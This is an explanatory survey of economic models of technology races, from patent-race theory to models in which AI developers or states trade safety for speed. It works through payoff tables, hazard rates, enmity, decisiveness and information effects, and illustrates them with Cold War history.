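# Economic models of technology races and the under-provision of safety

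## What a race model contains

A technology race is a contest in which several firms or countries work towards the same invention and the first to reach it gains the most. Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s, at first to understand how much rivals for a patent spend on research and how soon the invention arrives. In newer models, the technology may also cause a disaster that harms every contestant, and hurrying makes the disaster more likely. Economists use these models to study how much safety the contestants give up, and whether they give up more than they themselves would like.

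Most of the recent models concern artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that call and the obvious obstacle to it: a company may see no point in holding back when its competitors would carry on regardless. A race model is a way to check that reasoning. It is a game in the economist's sense, with a list of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. In a race, arriving earlier improves a player's payoff relative to its rivals' payoffs.

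### Players, choices and chances

The players are usually two or three companies, sometimes two states. Their choices vary more from model to model. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each company chooses once what share of its computing power goes into capability research. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed at any moment, to anywhere between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players choose whether to deploy now or wait. The simplest version, from the RAND think tank, is Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in which two countries each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one.

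Speed can be dangerous for different reasons in these models. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country accelerates by diverting resources from reducing risk. Gan holds safety spending fixed, but speed still does harm because safety knowledge takes time to build up, so a faster company reaches each level of capability with less of it.

Moving faster improves the chance of winning. In the RAND game, a country that sticks to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins less than half the time. Gan uses a formula in which every month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by the same factor. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises a firm's chance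 of winning. It ranges from zero, where the winner is random, to very high levels, where the first to arrive is almost certain to win. Only relative position counts in Gan's formula, so if every company arrived a month earlier, their chances would stay the same.

Nearly every model here assumes that arriving first brings an advantage, which may not be true. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that latecomers can copy the leader's research and enter with a clearer view of customers and regulation. They describe their own analysis as covering one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which there is at least a moderate first-mover advantage.

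Race models represent disaster as a probability or, if the model runs through time, as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the event happens in that period is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, the hazard is 1% a month for a year, so H is 0.12 and the probability of disaster is about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each later month's hazard applies only if disaster has not already happened.

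Modellers differ on what drives the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. There is no risk at or below the threshold, and a firm that pauses above it remains at risk until the threshold catches up. Gan's model includes this kind of risk, which comes from using a system of a given capability, and adds a second from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause immediately ends only the second risk. In both papers, a disaster at any one firm wipes out every firm's future payoffs.

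A firm's payoff consists of a prize, which it gets only by winning, and a stake, which it keeps if no disaster happens, whoever wins. For example, a company that comes second may still have a valuable business. Some models have no finishing line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm earns a stream of profit that rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. This fits the possibility, raised by Askell and colleagues, that AI development is a perpetual race to stay ahead.

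Economists predict what the firms will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. All the firms may still dislike the outcome.

### Careful or hurried

Two firms are developing the same technology, and each can be careful or hurry. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, but both get 0 if there is a disaster. The probability of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one hurries and 25% if both hurry. If the firms make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time. When both are careful, each firm's expected payoff is 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

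| Choices | Chance of disaster | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | 47.5 each |
| One hurries | 15% | 68 for the hurried firm, 17 for the careful one |
| Both hurry | 25% | 37.5 each |

If its rival is careful, a firm gets a payoff of 68 by hurrying and 47.5 by being careful. If its rival hurries, the firm gets 37.5 by hurrying and 17 by being careful. Each firm therefore does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to hurry. Each then gets 37.5, although each would get 47.5 if both were careful.

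A firm that hurries alone gains 20.5, and this gain has two parts. If the chance of disaster stayed at 5% and only the chances of winning changed, from 50–50 to 80–20, the hurrier would gain 28.5 and the rival would lose 28.5. This is business stealing, a gain to one firm that is purely a loss to another. The extra ten percentage points of risk then reduce the hurrier's expected payoff by 8 and the rival's by 2, but the hurrier takes only its own loss into account.

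That last 2 is an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's action imposes on others and that the party leaves out of its own calculation. This report calls it a hazard externality when the cost is disaster risk created by a firm's speed. The externality is small in this version only because a careful firm facing a hurried rival has so little left to lose.

A firm that switches from hurried to careful lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points for both firms. It can't keep that protection for itself, and the rival's benefit doesn't reduce its own. Economists call anything with those two properties a public good; a flood wall is a familiar example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the same idea to a harm, treating the loss of control over a superintelligent AI as a "public cost" that threatens both the developer and the rival.

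Private parties tend to supply too little of a public good because each weighs the whole cost of supplying it against only its own share of the benefit. With two equal firms, half the benefit of one firm's restraint goes to the other, and with four, three quarters goes to the others. A race gives firms another reason to undersupply safety. Someone who pays for a flood wall loses only money, but a firm that slows down to be safer also gives its rival a better chance at the prize.

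The argument covers only risks that threaten everyone. A firm has private reasons to make its own product safe, since customers avoid dangerous products and courts award damages. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies, which also gain by getting to market early, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear the cost of failure. They expect those pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

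### Two benchmarks

A claim that firms supply too little safety needs a standard of comparison, and the literature uses two. The first, the joint-profit benchmark, is the set of choices that would maximise the firms' total payoff. In the example the total is 95 if both are careful, 85 if one hurries and 75 if both do, so the benchmark is for both to be careful. One of the firms gets the prize in any case, so the total depends only on the chance that there is a prize to win. This standard requires no view about the public interest, because it judges the firms' choices only by their own combined payoff.

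The social optimum is the choice that is best once consumers and third parties are counted too, and it can require more or less caution than the joint-profit benchmark. Suppose a disaster would cost outsiders 10,000. Even careful development then carries an expected loss to them of 500, against a joint profit of 95, so it would be better not to build the technology at all unless consumers gain a great deal. Suppose instead that a disaster would harm only the firms, and that consumers gain more than 20 in expectation from having the technology sooner. Society is then better off if both firms hurry, although both firms lose by it. Askell and colleagues give price wars as a real example of the second case. Every firm in a price war would be better off if all of them stopped, but customers benefit from the low prices.

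A finding that racing is bad for the racers doesn't settle whether it is bad for everyone else. Gan states that the coordinated speed in that paper is a joint-profit result, which leaves out consumers' gains and any losses beyond the companies' own. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, and remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted wider losses. Papers don't all label their benchmarks the same way. Tan compares the race with a "social planner" whose loss from ruin is 2D, where each of the two players counts only D. Because that sum covers only the two players, the benchmark is closer to a joint-profit one as defined here.

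### The same firms with something to lose

Suppose each firm also has a stake, an amount B that it keeps if no disaster happens, whether or not it wins the prize. Hurrying still adds 20.5 to a firm's expected winnings, even if its rival also hurries (37.5 − 17 = 20.5). But hurrying also lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by ten percentage points, which reduces the expected value of the stake by 0.1 × B. A firm therefore gains from hurrying only if 0.1 × B is less than 20.5, that is, if B is below 205.

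At B = 300, each firm expects 332.5 if both are careful, while a firm that hurries alone expects 323. Against a hurried rival, a careful firm expects 272 and a hurried one expects 262.5. Each firm does best by being careful whatever its rival does, so neither hurries. Only the payoffs have changed; the firms and the technology are the same as before, including the disaster probabilities and the 80% chance for a firm that hurries alone.

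The loss from racing grows with the stake until the stake reaches the threshold at which racing stops. At B = 200, just under that threshold, a firm gains only 0.5 by hurrying when its rival is careful, while the rival loses 50.5. When both hurry, each ends up 50 worse off than if both had been careful, compared with 10 worse off when there was no stake.

The version without a stake is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In this game, each player does best by defecting (here, hurrying) whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. People often describe the AI race this way, but some object. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, rejects the label in its title. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between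 states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better course for states that put survival first. Much of this disagreement is about payoffs, and the two values of B show how much the answer can depend on them.

A model's results also depend on how risk changes with the number of countries that accelerate. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country accelerating is enough to bring the full shared cost. If that cost is smaller than the expected gain from accelerating alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is larger, the game is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both countries hold back and one where both accelerate. Both accelerating is an equilibrium because, if one country accelerates, the other adds no danger by doing the same.

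The worked example behaves the same way if the stake stays at 300 and one hurried firm is enough to raise the chance of disaster to 25%.

| Choices | Each hurried firm adds 10 points of risk | One hurried firm brings the full 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 332.5 each | 332.5 each |
| One hurries | 323 for the hurried firm, 272 for the careful one | 285 for the hurried firm, 240 for the careful one |
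| Both hurry | 262.5 each | 262.5 each |

In the right-hand column, care is still the best reply to a careful rival, but if the rival hurries, hurrying now beats care by 262.5 to 240. A firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. Askell and colleagues express this as a condition on trust, under which a firm should cooperate if, given the probability that the other side will cooperate, its expected payoff from cooperating exceeds its expected payoff from defecting. With these numbers, a firm should be careful if it puts the chance of a careful rival above roughly 32%. Trust is irrelevant in the left-hand column, where care is better whatever the rival does, and in the first version, without a stake, where hurrying is always better.

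The example allows only two speeds, while real firms choose from a whole range, so it leaves open what determines a firm's speed. The patent-race literature began with this question. The example also leaves open which payoffs matter, and how large the stake has to be, relative to the prize and to decisiveness, before firms hold back.

Hurrying does not require recklessness, in the sense of caring little about disaster, underestimating its probability or valuing victory unusually highly. The two firms in the example had none of these traits. They knew every probability and counted the loss of their own payoffs in full, but still hurried at any stake below 205. Whether human players have to be reckless to hurry is partly an empirical question, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests whether people respond mainly to the level of risk, their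 own taste for risk, or their position in the race.

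## Patent races: how rivalry sets the date of arrival

In a patent race, firms can choose any speed they are willing to pay for, and the invention is harmless. A patent gives the first inventor a temporary monopoly, which is a convenient prize to model. The main models of these races appeared between 1979 and 1987.

### The exponential race

Firm i chooses h_i, its hazard rate of a breakthrough, and pays a cost c(h_i) per unit of time until some firm succeeds. This cost rises more than proportionally with h_i. The first firm to succeed gets a prize worth V, and the others get nothing. All firms discount future money at a rate r.

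Let H be the sum of the firms' hazards. The expected wait for the invention is 1/H, and firm i wins with probability h_i/H. While the race is on, firm i expects to earn h_i V − c(h_i) per unit of time. The race is still on at time t with probability e^(−Ht), and discounting multiplies anything earned at t by e^(−rt). Adding up over all future moments gives the firm's value:

W_i = (h_i V − c(h_i)) / (r + H)

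Rivals' hazards appear only in the denominator, next to the discount rate. A faster rival therefore affects firm i exactly as greater impatience would.

To find the firm's best speed, differentiate W_i with respect to h_i, which is also part of H, and set the result to zero. After rearranging, this gives:

c′(h_i) = V − W_i

Here c′ is the marginal cost of speed, the cost of going slightly faster. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives the condition in this form. A firm that succeeds collects V but gives up its place in the race, which was worth W_i. Success therefore adds only V − W_i, and the firm increases its speed until the marginal cost equals that gain.

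Now suppose one owner controls both firms in a two-firm race and maximises W_1 + W_2. The same steps give a different condition:

c′(h_i) = V − W_1 − W_2

The only change is that a common owner also subtracts the value of firm 2's place in the race, which becomes worthless when firm 1 succeeds. An independent firm 1 has no reason to count that loss.

### Two firms and a prize of 10

Let V = 10, r = 1 and c(h) = h²/2, so the marginal cost of speed is h. For two identical firms, the racing condition becomes 1.5h² − 9h − 10 = 0 and the joint-profit condition h² + h − 10 = 0.

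| | Joint profit | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of each firm | 2.70 | 6.96 |
| Expected arrival | 0.185 | 0.072 |
| Value of each firm | 3.65 | 3.04 |

If the unit of time is a decade, r = 1 means a discount rate of about 10% a year, and racing brings the expected arrival forward from about 22 months to about nine. Each firm works 2.6 times as fast as it would under joint ownership and spends 6.6 times as much per unit of time, but its chance of winning is still one half.

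Business stealing accounts for the whole gap between the two speeds. If both firms are at the joint-profit speed and firm 1 goes slightly faster, its value rises at a rate of 0.57 per unit of extra hazard and firm 2's falls at the same rate. Firm 1 therefore speeds up, even though the industry gains nothing. If firm 2 stays where it is, firm 1 does best at a hazard of 5.67, which raises its value by 0.69 and lowers firm 2's by 1.15. The industry loses 0.47, because over that range the extra speed costs more than it is worth to the two firms together. Firm 2 speeds up in turn, and the firms stop adjusting only when both reach a hazard of 6.96.

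### More rivals, and firms already in the market

The effect of adding rivals depends on when firms pay for their research. In the model above, they pay as they go. Lee and Wilde (1980) introduced this assumption in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modifying a model that Loury (1979) had published under the same main title. In Loury's model, each firm pays for its whole research programme at the start. The firm's value is then h_i V/(r + H) − c(h_i), and it cannot recover any of the cost if a rival wins early.

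The table below shows the solutions to both versions with V = 10, r = 1 and the same cost function. Hazards can be compared within a column but not between columns, because firms pay h²/2 once in Loury's model and per unit of time in Lee and Wilde's.

| Number of firms | Pay as you go: hazard of each firm | Pay as you go: expected arrival | Pay up front: hazard of each firm | Pay up front: expected arrival |
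|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.96 | 0.072 | 1.53 | 0.326 |
| 3 | 8.09 | 0.041 | 1.40 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 8.62 | 0.029 | 1.29 | 0.194 |

When firms pay up front, an extra rival makes each firm less likely to recover its investment, so each invests less in speed. When firms pay as they go, an extra rival lowers W_i, the value of staying in the race. A firm then gives up less by winning and ending the race, so it speeds up its research.

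Vickers warns against treating these results as opposites, because one concerns a lump sum and the other a rate of spending. A firm that spends faster in a shorter race may spend less in total. In the example, going from two firms to four raises each firm's hazard by about a quarter but cuts its expected total spending from 1.74 to 1.08. Real research needs both laboratories, which a firm pays for in advance, and researchers, whom it pays until the project ends. When Vickers combined the two kinds of cost, extra rivals had an ambiguous effect on each firm's effort. The effect on the date is more robust, since more firms bring the invention forward in both original models.

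Under free entry, firms keep joining the race until none expects a profit. A firm's efficient size is the one with the lowest cost per unit of hazard. Vickers shows that, with free entry, Loury's firms end up smaller than this and Lee and Wilde's end up larger. In a 1980 paper, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz assumed that each firm ignores its own effect on the arrival date. Their firms choose the efficient size, though there may be too many or too few of them.

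Losers get nothing in these models, but in practice they can often imitate the winner. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) gives imitators a payoff of their own and lets firms vary their research over time. A larger payoff for imitators slows every firm's research. Extra rivals raise each firm's effort if patent protection is perfect, but may lower it if imitators also profit. Both effects occur in the exponential race. If a loser gets 4 instead of nothing, two firms each choose a hazard of 4.74 instead of 6.96. If losers get 9, a third competitor lowers each firm's hazard from 2.58 to 2.21, because losing is now nearly as good as winning and each firm can leave more of the research to others.

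Reinganum's firms also speed up as time passes, but Vickers traces this to two modelling choices. The race has a fixed final date, which Reinganum calls "Doomsday" although it involves no catastrophe, and research costs are discounted while the prize is not. When Vickers discounts both and moves the final date far into the future, each firm keeps to the constant speed of Lee and Wilde's model.

So far the firms have been identical. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked in 1982 what happens when one of them already has a monopoly that the invention threatens. They treated the race as an auction for the patent. A monopolist usually earns more than two competitors together, so the incumbent has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain, and it outbids the newcomer to keep its monopoly. Reinganum, in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, made the date of success uncertain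 and reached the opposite conclusion, that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and usually loses. The condition c′ = V − W helps explain why. The incumbent earns profits from its old product until the race ends, so its W is high. If the invention would wipe out the old product whoever wins, the incumbent therefore has less reason to hurry.

### Leaders and laggards

In the exponential race, a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, so past research cannot put it ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, object that such a contest is not really a race, and in their own models research accumulates.

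The starting case has two firms whose hazard rate, the chance of making the discovery at any given moment if they haven't already, rises with the time they have spent on research. Firm 1 begins slightly earlier. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one research programme but not for two. If both firms carried on, firm 1 would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and it would then be certain to stay. Firm 2 would still face a loss at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so firm 2 drops out at once rather than spend money on a race it would later abandon. This happens however short the head start is, even if firm 2 would have had almost as good a chance as firm 1 of making the discovery first.

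The result depends on firm 2 never being able to overtake. Overtaking becomes possible if research has stages, because the firm that is behind may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival. It also becomes possible if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues study the delay with a game in which a firm needs a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period it can take one step, take two steps at more than twice the cost of one, or do nothing, and it sees its rival's move only afterwards. If both firms finish in the same period, the patent goes to the one that has taken more steps, and a coin toss decides an exact tie.

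Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. If the firms are level with one step to go, both take two steps, and each expects a profit of 50 − 20 = 30. Each firm takes the extra step only to avoid losing the patent to a rival that takes two. The extra step does not bring the invention forward, since a single firm taking one step would finish in the same period at a cost of 8.

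If firm 1 has one step to go and firm 2 has two, firm 1's position is worth 80 and firm 2's is worth nothing. Firm 2 gives up with probability 0.76. Otherwise it takes two steps, hoping that firm 1 takes only one and that firm 2 wins the resulting coin toss. Firm 1 guards against this by taking two steps with probability 0.6. A firm that falls two or more steps behind always gives up, and the leader then proceeds at the cheaper pace, as a monopolist would. As the delay in seeing a rival's moves approaches zero, even the smallest lead becomes decisive again.

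The closeness of the race matters in other models too. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies a race without uncertainty. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour only in the opening stage, if at all. Which firm wins depends partly on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. With uncertainty, the laggard usually keeps trying. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage model, and both firms speed up if the follower draws level.

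When research accumulates, the number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to how soon an invention will arrive. Two evenly matched firms may produce it much sooner, while a firm with a secure lead over several others may behave much like a monopolist. This applies to a race with a single prize and a finishing line. If the leader has to win again every year, its lead is less secure and gives it less reason to slow down.

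### Moving early to avoid being second

Sometimes the technology already exists and firms only have to decide when to adopt it. Waiting may make sense because adoption gets cheaper, but the firm that moves first gains an advantage over its rival. Economists call this a pre-emption game, in which each firm moves early for fear that a rival will move first. Tan's choice between deploying now and waiting is a similar game, with a shared risk of ruin.

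Suppose two firms can adopt a new technology in any month. The first to adopt gets 2.5 for every month it has waited, up to a maximum of 60 in month 24, and the other gets 40 no matter when the first adopts. Each firm would like to go first in month 24. But if one plans to, its rival is better off adopting in month 23 for 57.5 than following for 40. The same reasoning rules out month 23, then month 22, and so on back to month 16, when going first is worth 40. Neither firm then minds whether it leads or follows, so one adopts and the other follows. A firm that was certain of going first would have waited eight months longer and earned 60.

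When two firms compete to adopt a new technology, fear of the rival pushes the first adoption earlier until leading is no better than following. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, establish this result for two firms and show that it does not generally hold for more than two. They also find that if the gain from moving first is small enough, the firms can both wait and adopt together at the late date that suits them best. They can do this without an agreement, but each must prefer the joint late date to what it could get by adopting first.

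### Too fast for the firms, too slow for everyone else

In the exponential race, firms move faster than would maximize their joint profit, but they can still move too slowly for society because an inventor rarely collects the full value of an invention. Patents expire, rivals find ways around them, and most customers pay less than the product is worth to them.

The example with a prize of 10 shows how large the shortfall must be before even racing firms are too slow. Let S be the value of the invention to everyone, including the firms, and keep the same two laboratories. The best hazard for society then solves h² + h − S = 0, which is the joint-profit condition with S in place of the prize. The hazard under racing is 6.96. This is much too fast if S is 10, when the best hazard is 2.70, and too slow if S is 100, when the best hazard is 9.51. The racing hazard matches the best one when S is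 about 55. Between 10 and 55, the race is too fast for society, but a jointly owned pair of laboratories would be too slow. A different prize or discount rate would change the threshold of 55.

A bigger prize speeds up firms that are too slow, but it can also lead to wasted effort. In the step-by-step game of Fudenberg and colleagues, a more valuable patent makes tied rivals keep up the expensive pace for longer and encourages a firm one step behind to keep chasing. They judge this harmful to welfare unless the gain from earlier discovery covers the extra cost.

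In all of these models, a firm that speeds up harms only its rivals. It lowers their chances of winning the prize and spends more on research, while customers get the invention sooner. The firms have no safety decision to make, because speed costs them only money and the invention works equally well whenever it arrives. Racing reduces the firms' combined value from 7.30 to 6.08 in the exponential example. Because any firm can stay out and lose nothing, competition can at most eliminate their whole expected profit.

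## Trading safety for speed in a single choice

In a patent race, firms spend money to move faster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which developers move faster by reducing safety instead. Each team chooses its level of safety once, and those choices decide the race; the model does not represent the passage of time. Many later models of AI races adapt this one, which was first published as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and then appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016.

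### Capability minus safety

Each team has a fixed capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. The team chooses its safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that no disaster happens is the winner's s, regardless of the safety levels the other teams chose.

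A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note that it may be low because arriving first brings little advantage. In the terms used earlier, every team has a stake of 1 − e and the winner gets an additional prize of e.

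Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest if it drops all precautions and the strongest drops none, but at µ = 2 it can't.

A team that takes more care loses only its position in the race. If every team took equally more care, their chances of winning would stay the same and a disaster would become less likely. With two teams, the total payoff is (2 − e) times the winner's safety, so the joint-profit benchmark is always complete safety. Any risk that remains in equilibrium comes from business stealing. The model isolates this effect, but it ignores the possibility that people hurry because they want the technology's benefits sooner.

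### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing less than s − D. It would then win and expect just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which means s > D/e.

Safety above D/e gives the second team an incentive to overtake, while safety below D/e adds risk without helping the leader. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. With a lead (D) of 0.2, its safety is 0.2 at e = 1, 0.4 at e = 0.5, and complete at e = 0.2 or below. At the highest enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 80% even though the leader is certain to win.

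The second team builds nothing in this equilibrium, but its presence lowers the leader's safety. At e = 0.5, the second team chooses a safety of 0.2, which makes its score equal to the leader's. The leader wins ties, but it would lose if it took any more care. Both teams would be better off if they both chose complete safety, since the leader would then get 1 instead of 0.4 and the second team 0.5 instead of 0.2. At e = 1, the second team gets 0 whether it loses safely or there is a disaster, so it has no reason to be careful.

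### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public case with two others. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two such teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by x/2. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(2e), again with a maximum of 1.

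In the other case, each team knows only its own capability. The solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each team uses a rule to choose its safety level based on its capability, and no team could do better on average by switching to a different rule. With two teams, the rule is s = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because low safety harms them only if they win, which they seldom do.

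The paper gives formulas for the overall chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have. For two teams they yield these values:

| Enmity e | Range of capability µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
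| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Less enmity between the teams and a wider range of capability both reduce the danger, whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually increases it. As the range of capability, µ, approaches zero, corner-cutting alone decides who wins, and the teams take no precautions.

Ignorance is safest in every row. Learning its own capability never makes a team more careful. Even the strongest team, with c = µ, chooses a safety level of µ/(1 + e), which is no more than the µ/(2e) it would choose without knowing its capability, and weaker teams choose less. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm from spreading true information.

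Whether teams should also know each other's capabilities is less clear. At e = 0.5, publishing all capabilities lowers the risk when µ is 1 and raises it when µ is 2. When capabilities are private, the winner is risky only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². When capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams with similar capabilities, and the chance of such a close race falls only as 1/µ. At e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if capabilities are private and 9.7% if they are public.

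Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real developers were close to the case of total ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know more. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, distinguish the capabilities that AI companies have deployed, which are public, from those they have internally, which are often private. Developers' present situation therefore falls between the second and third cases, which have no consistent ranking in the model.

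### When the better team can still lose

In this model, the smallest advantage in score wins the race for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a contest in which luck plays a part. Writing k for a state's score, its probability of winning against a rival j is

P(i wins) = exp(m k_i) / (exp(m k_i) + exp(m k_j)).

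The number m is decisiveness, and as it grows without limit, the contest becomes the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model. At m = 10, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning. The payoffs and the three states of knowledge are the same as before. The solution is again a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium when capabilities are public.

Cutting corners is attractive only if it reliably wins races. Two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2/(m × e), capped at 1, which is complete safety. At e = 1, they choose complete safety when m is 2 or less and 0.2 when m is 10, and their choice approaches 0 as m grows without limit.

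When one state is ahead, luck also sometimes lets the less careful laggard win. The table below gives the winner's expected safety at e = 1 when capabilities are public, calculated from the equilibrium conditions.

| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Highest score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row, a little luck makes the outcome worse. At m = 10 the leader chooses a safety of 0.57 and wins 82% of the time, but the other 18% of the time the laggard wins with a safety of only 0.12. At m = 5 the laggard wins more often, but both states choose higher safety, which makes up for most of the difference.

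Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness (m) always raises the risk, unless the risk is zero, when states know no one's capability or only their own. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher at the upper extreme of decisiveness than when decisiveness is near zero. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply and then falls slightly once m passes 20.

Revealing capabilities can therefore reduce or increase the danger. States that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut their safety sharply. In the main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities reduces the danger when m is below 6 and increases it when m is above 6. Close rivals respond strongly to a fall in decisiveness because each can see that a small cut in safety no longer secures the win. A state that can't see its rival's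 capabilities responds more slowly, since it may be far behind and need the extra speed anyway.

The reversal at 6 is specific to those values, and the danger from openness does not keep growing beyond it. If the highest score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5% with either private or public knowledge at the same µ and enmity. With a wider range of capability, public knowledge would remain more dangerous even then. Advice on whether developers should disclose their progress therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Total ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness, but a developer that already knows its own capability can hardly choose it.

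### Missiles, satellites and the atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented this build-up. Their example of disclosure setting off a race is the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead when it publicly demonstrated its capability, and the United States responded by launching its own satellite within four months.

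The examples fit the argument, but Emery-Xu and colleagues selected them to illustrate it, so they are not a test of it. The missile case concerns the number of weapons built, whereas the model concerns the chance that a new technology fails disastrously.

The history of the atomic bomb fits the model only in part. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had no predictable effect on who would succeed, and scientists in several countries still published their results on fission. Secrecy and spending grew as the estimates narrowed, which is expected when decisiveness rises. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race. Under the model, a leader that secure should have become fully careful,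 so something other than rivalry must have been driving the project by then.

### Two options instead of a range

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses nearly the same contest but gives two states only two options. A state can pause, with complete safety, or race, with a safety of 0.85. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster costs both states C. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster at zero, but adding C to every payoff here and dividing by 1 + C gives their payoffs, with enmity equal to W/(1 + C). A worse disaster therefore has exactly the same effect as lower enmity, although the paper presents the possibility that C exceeds 1 as a departure from their model.

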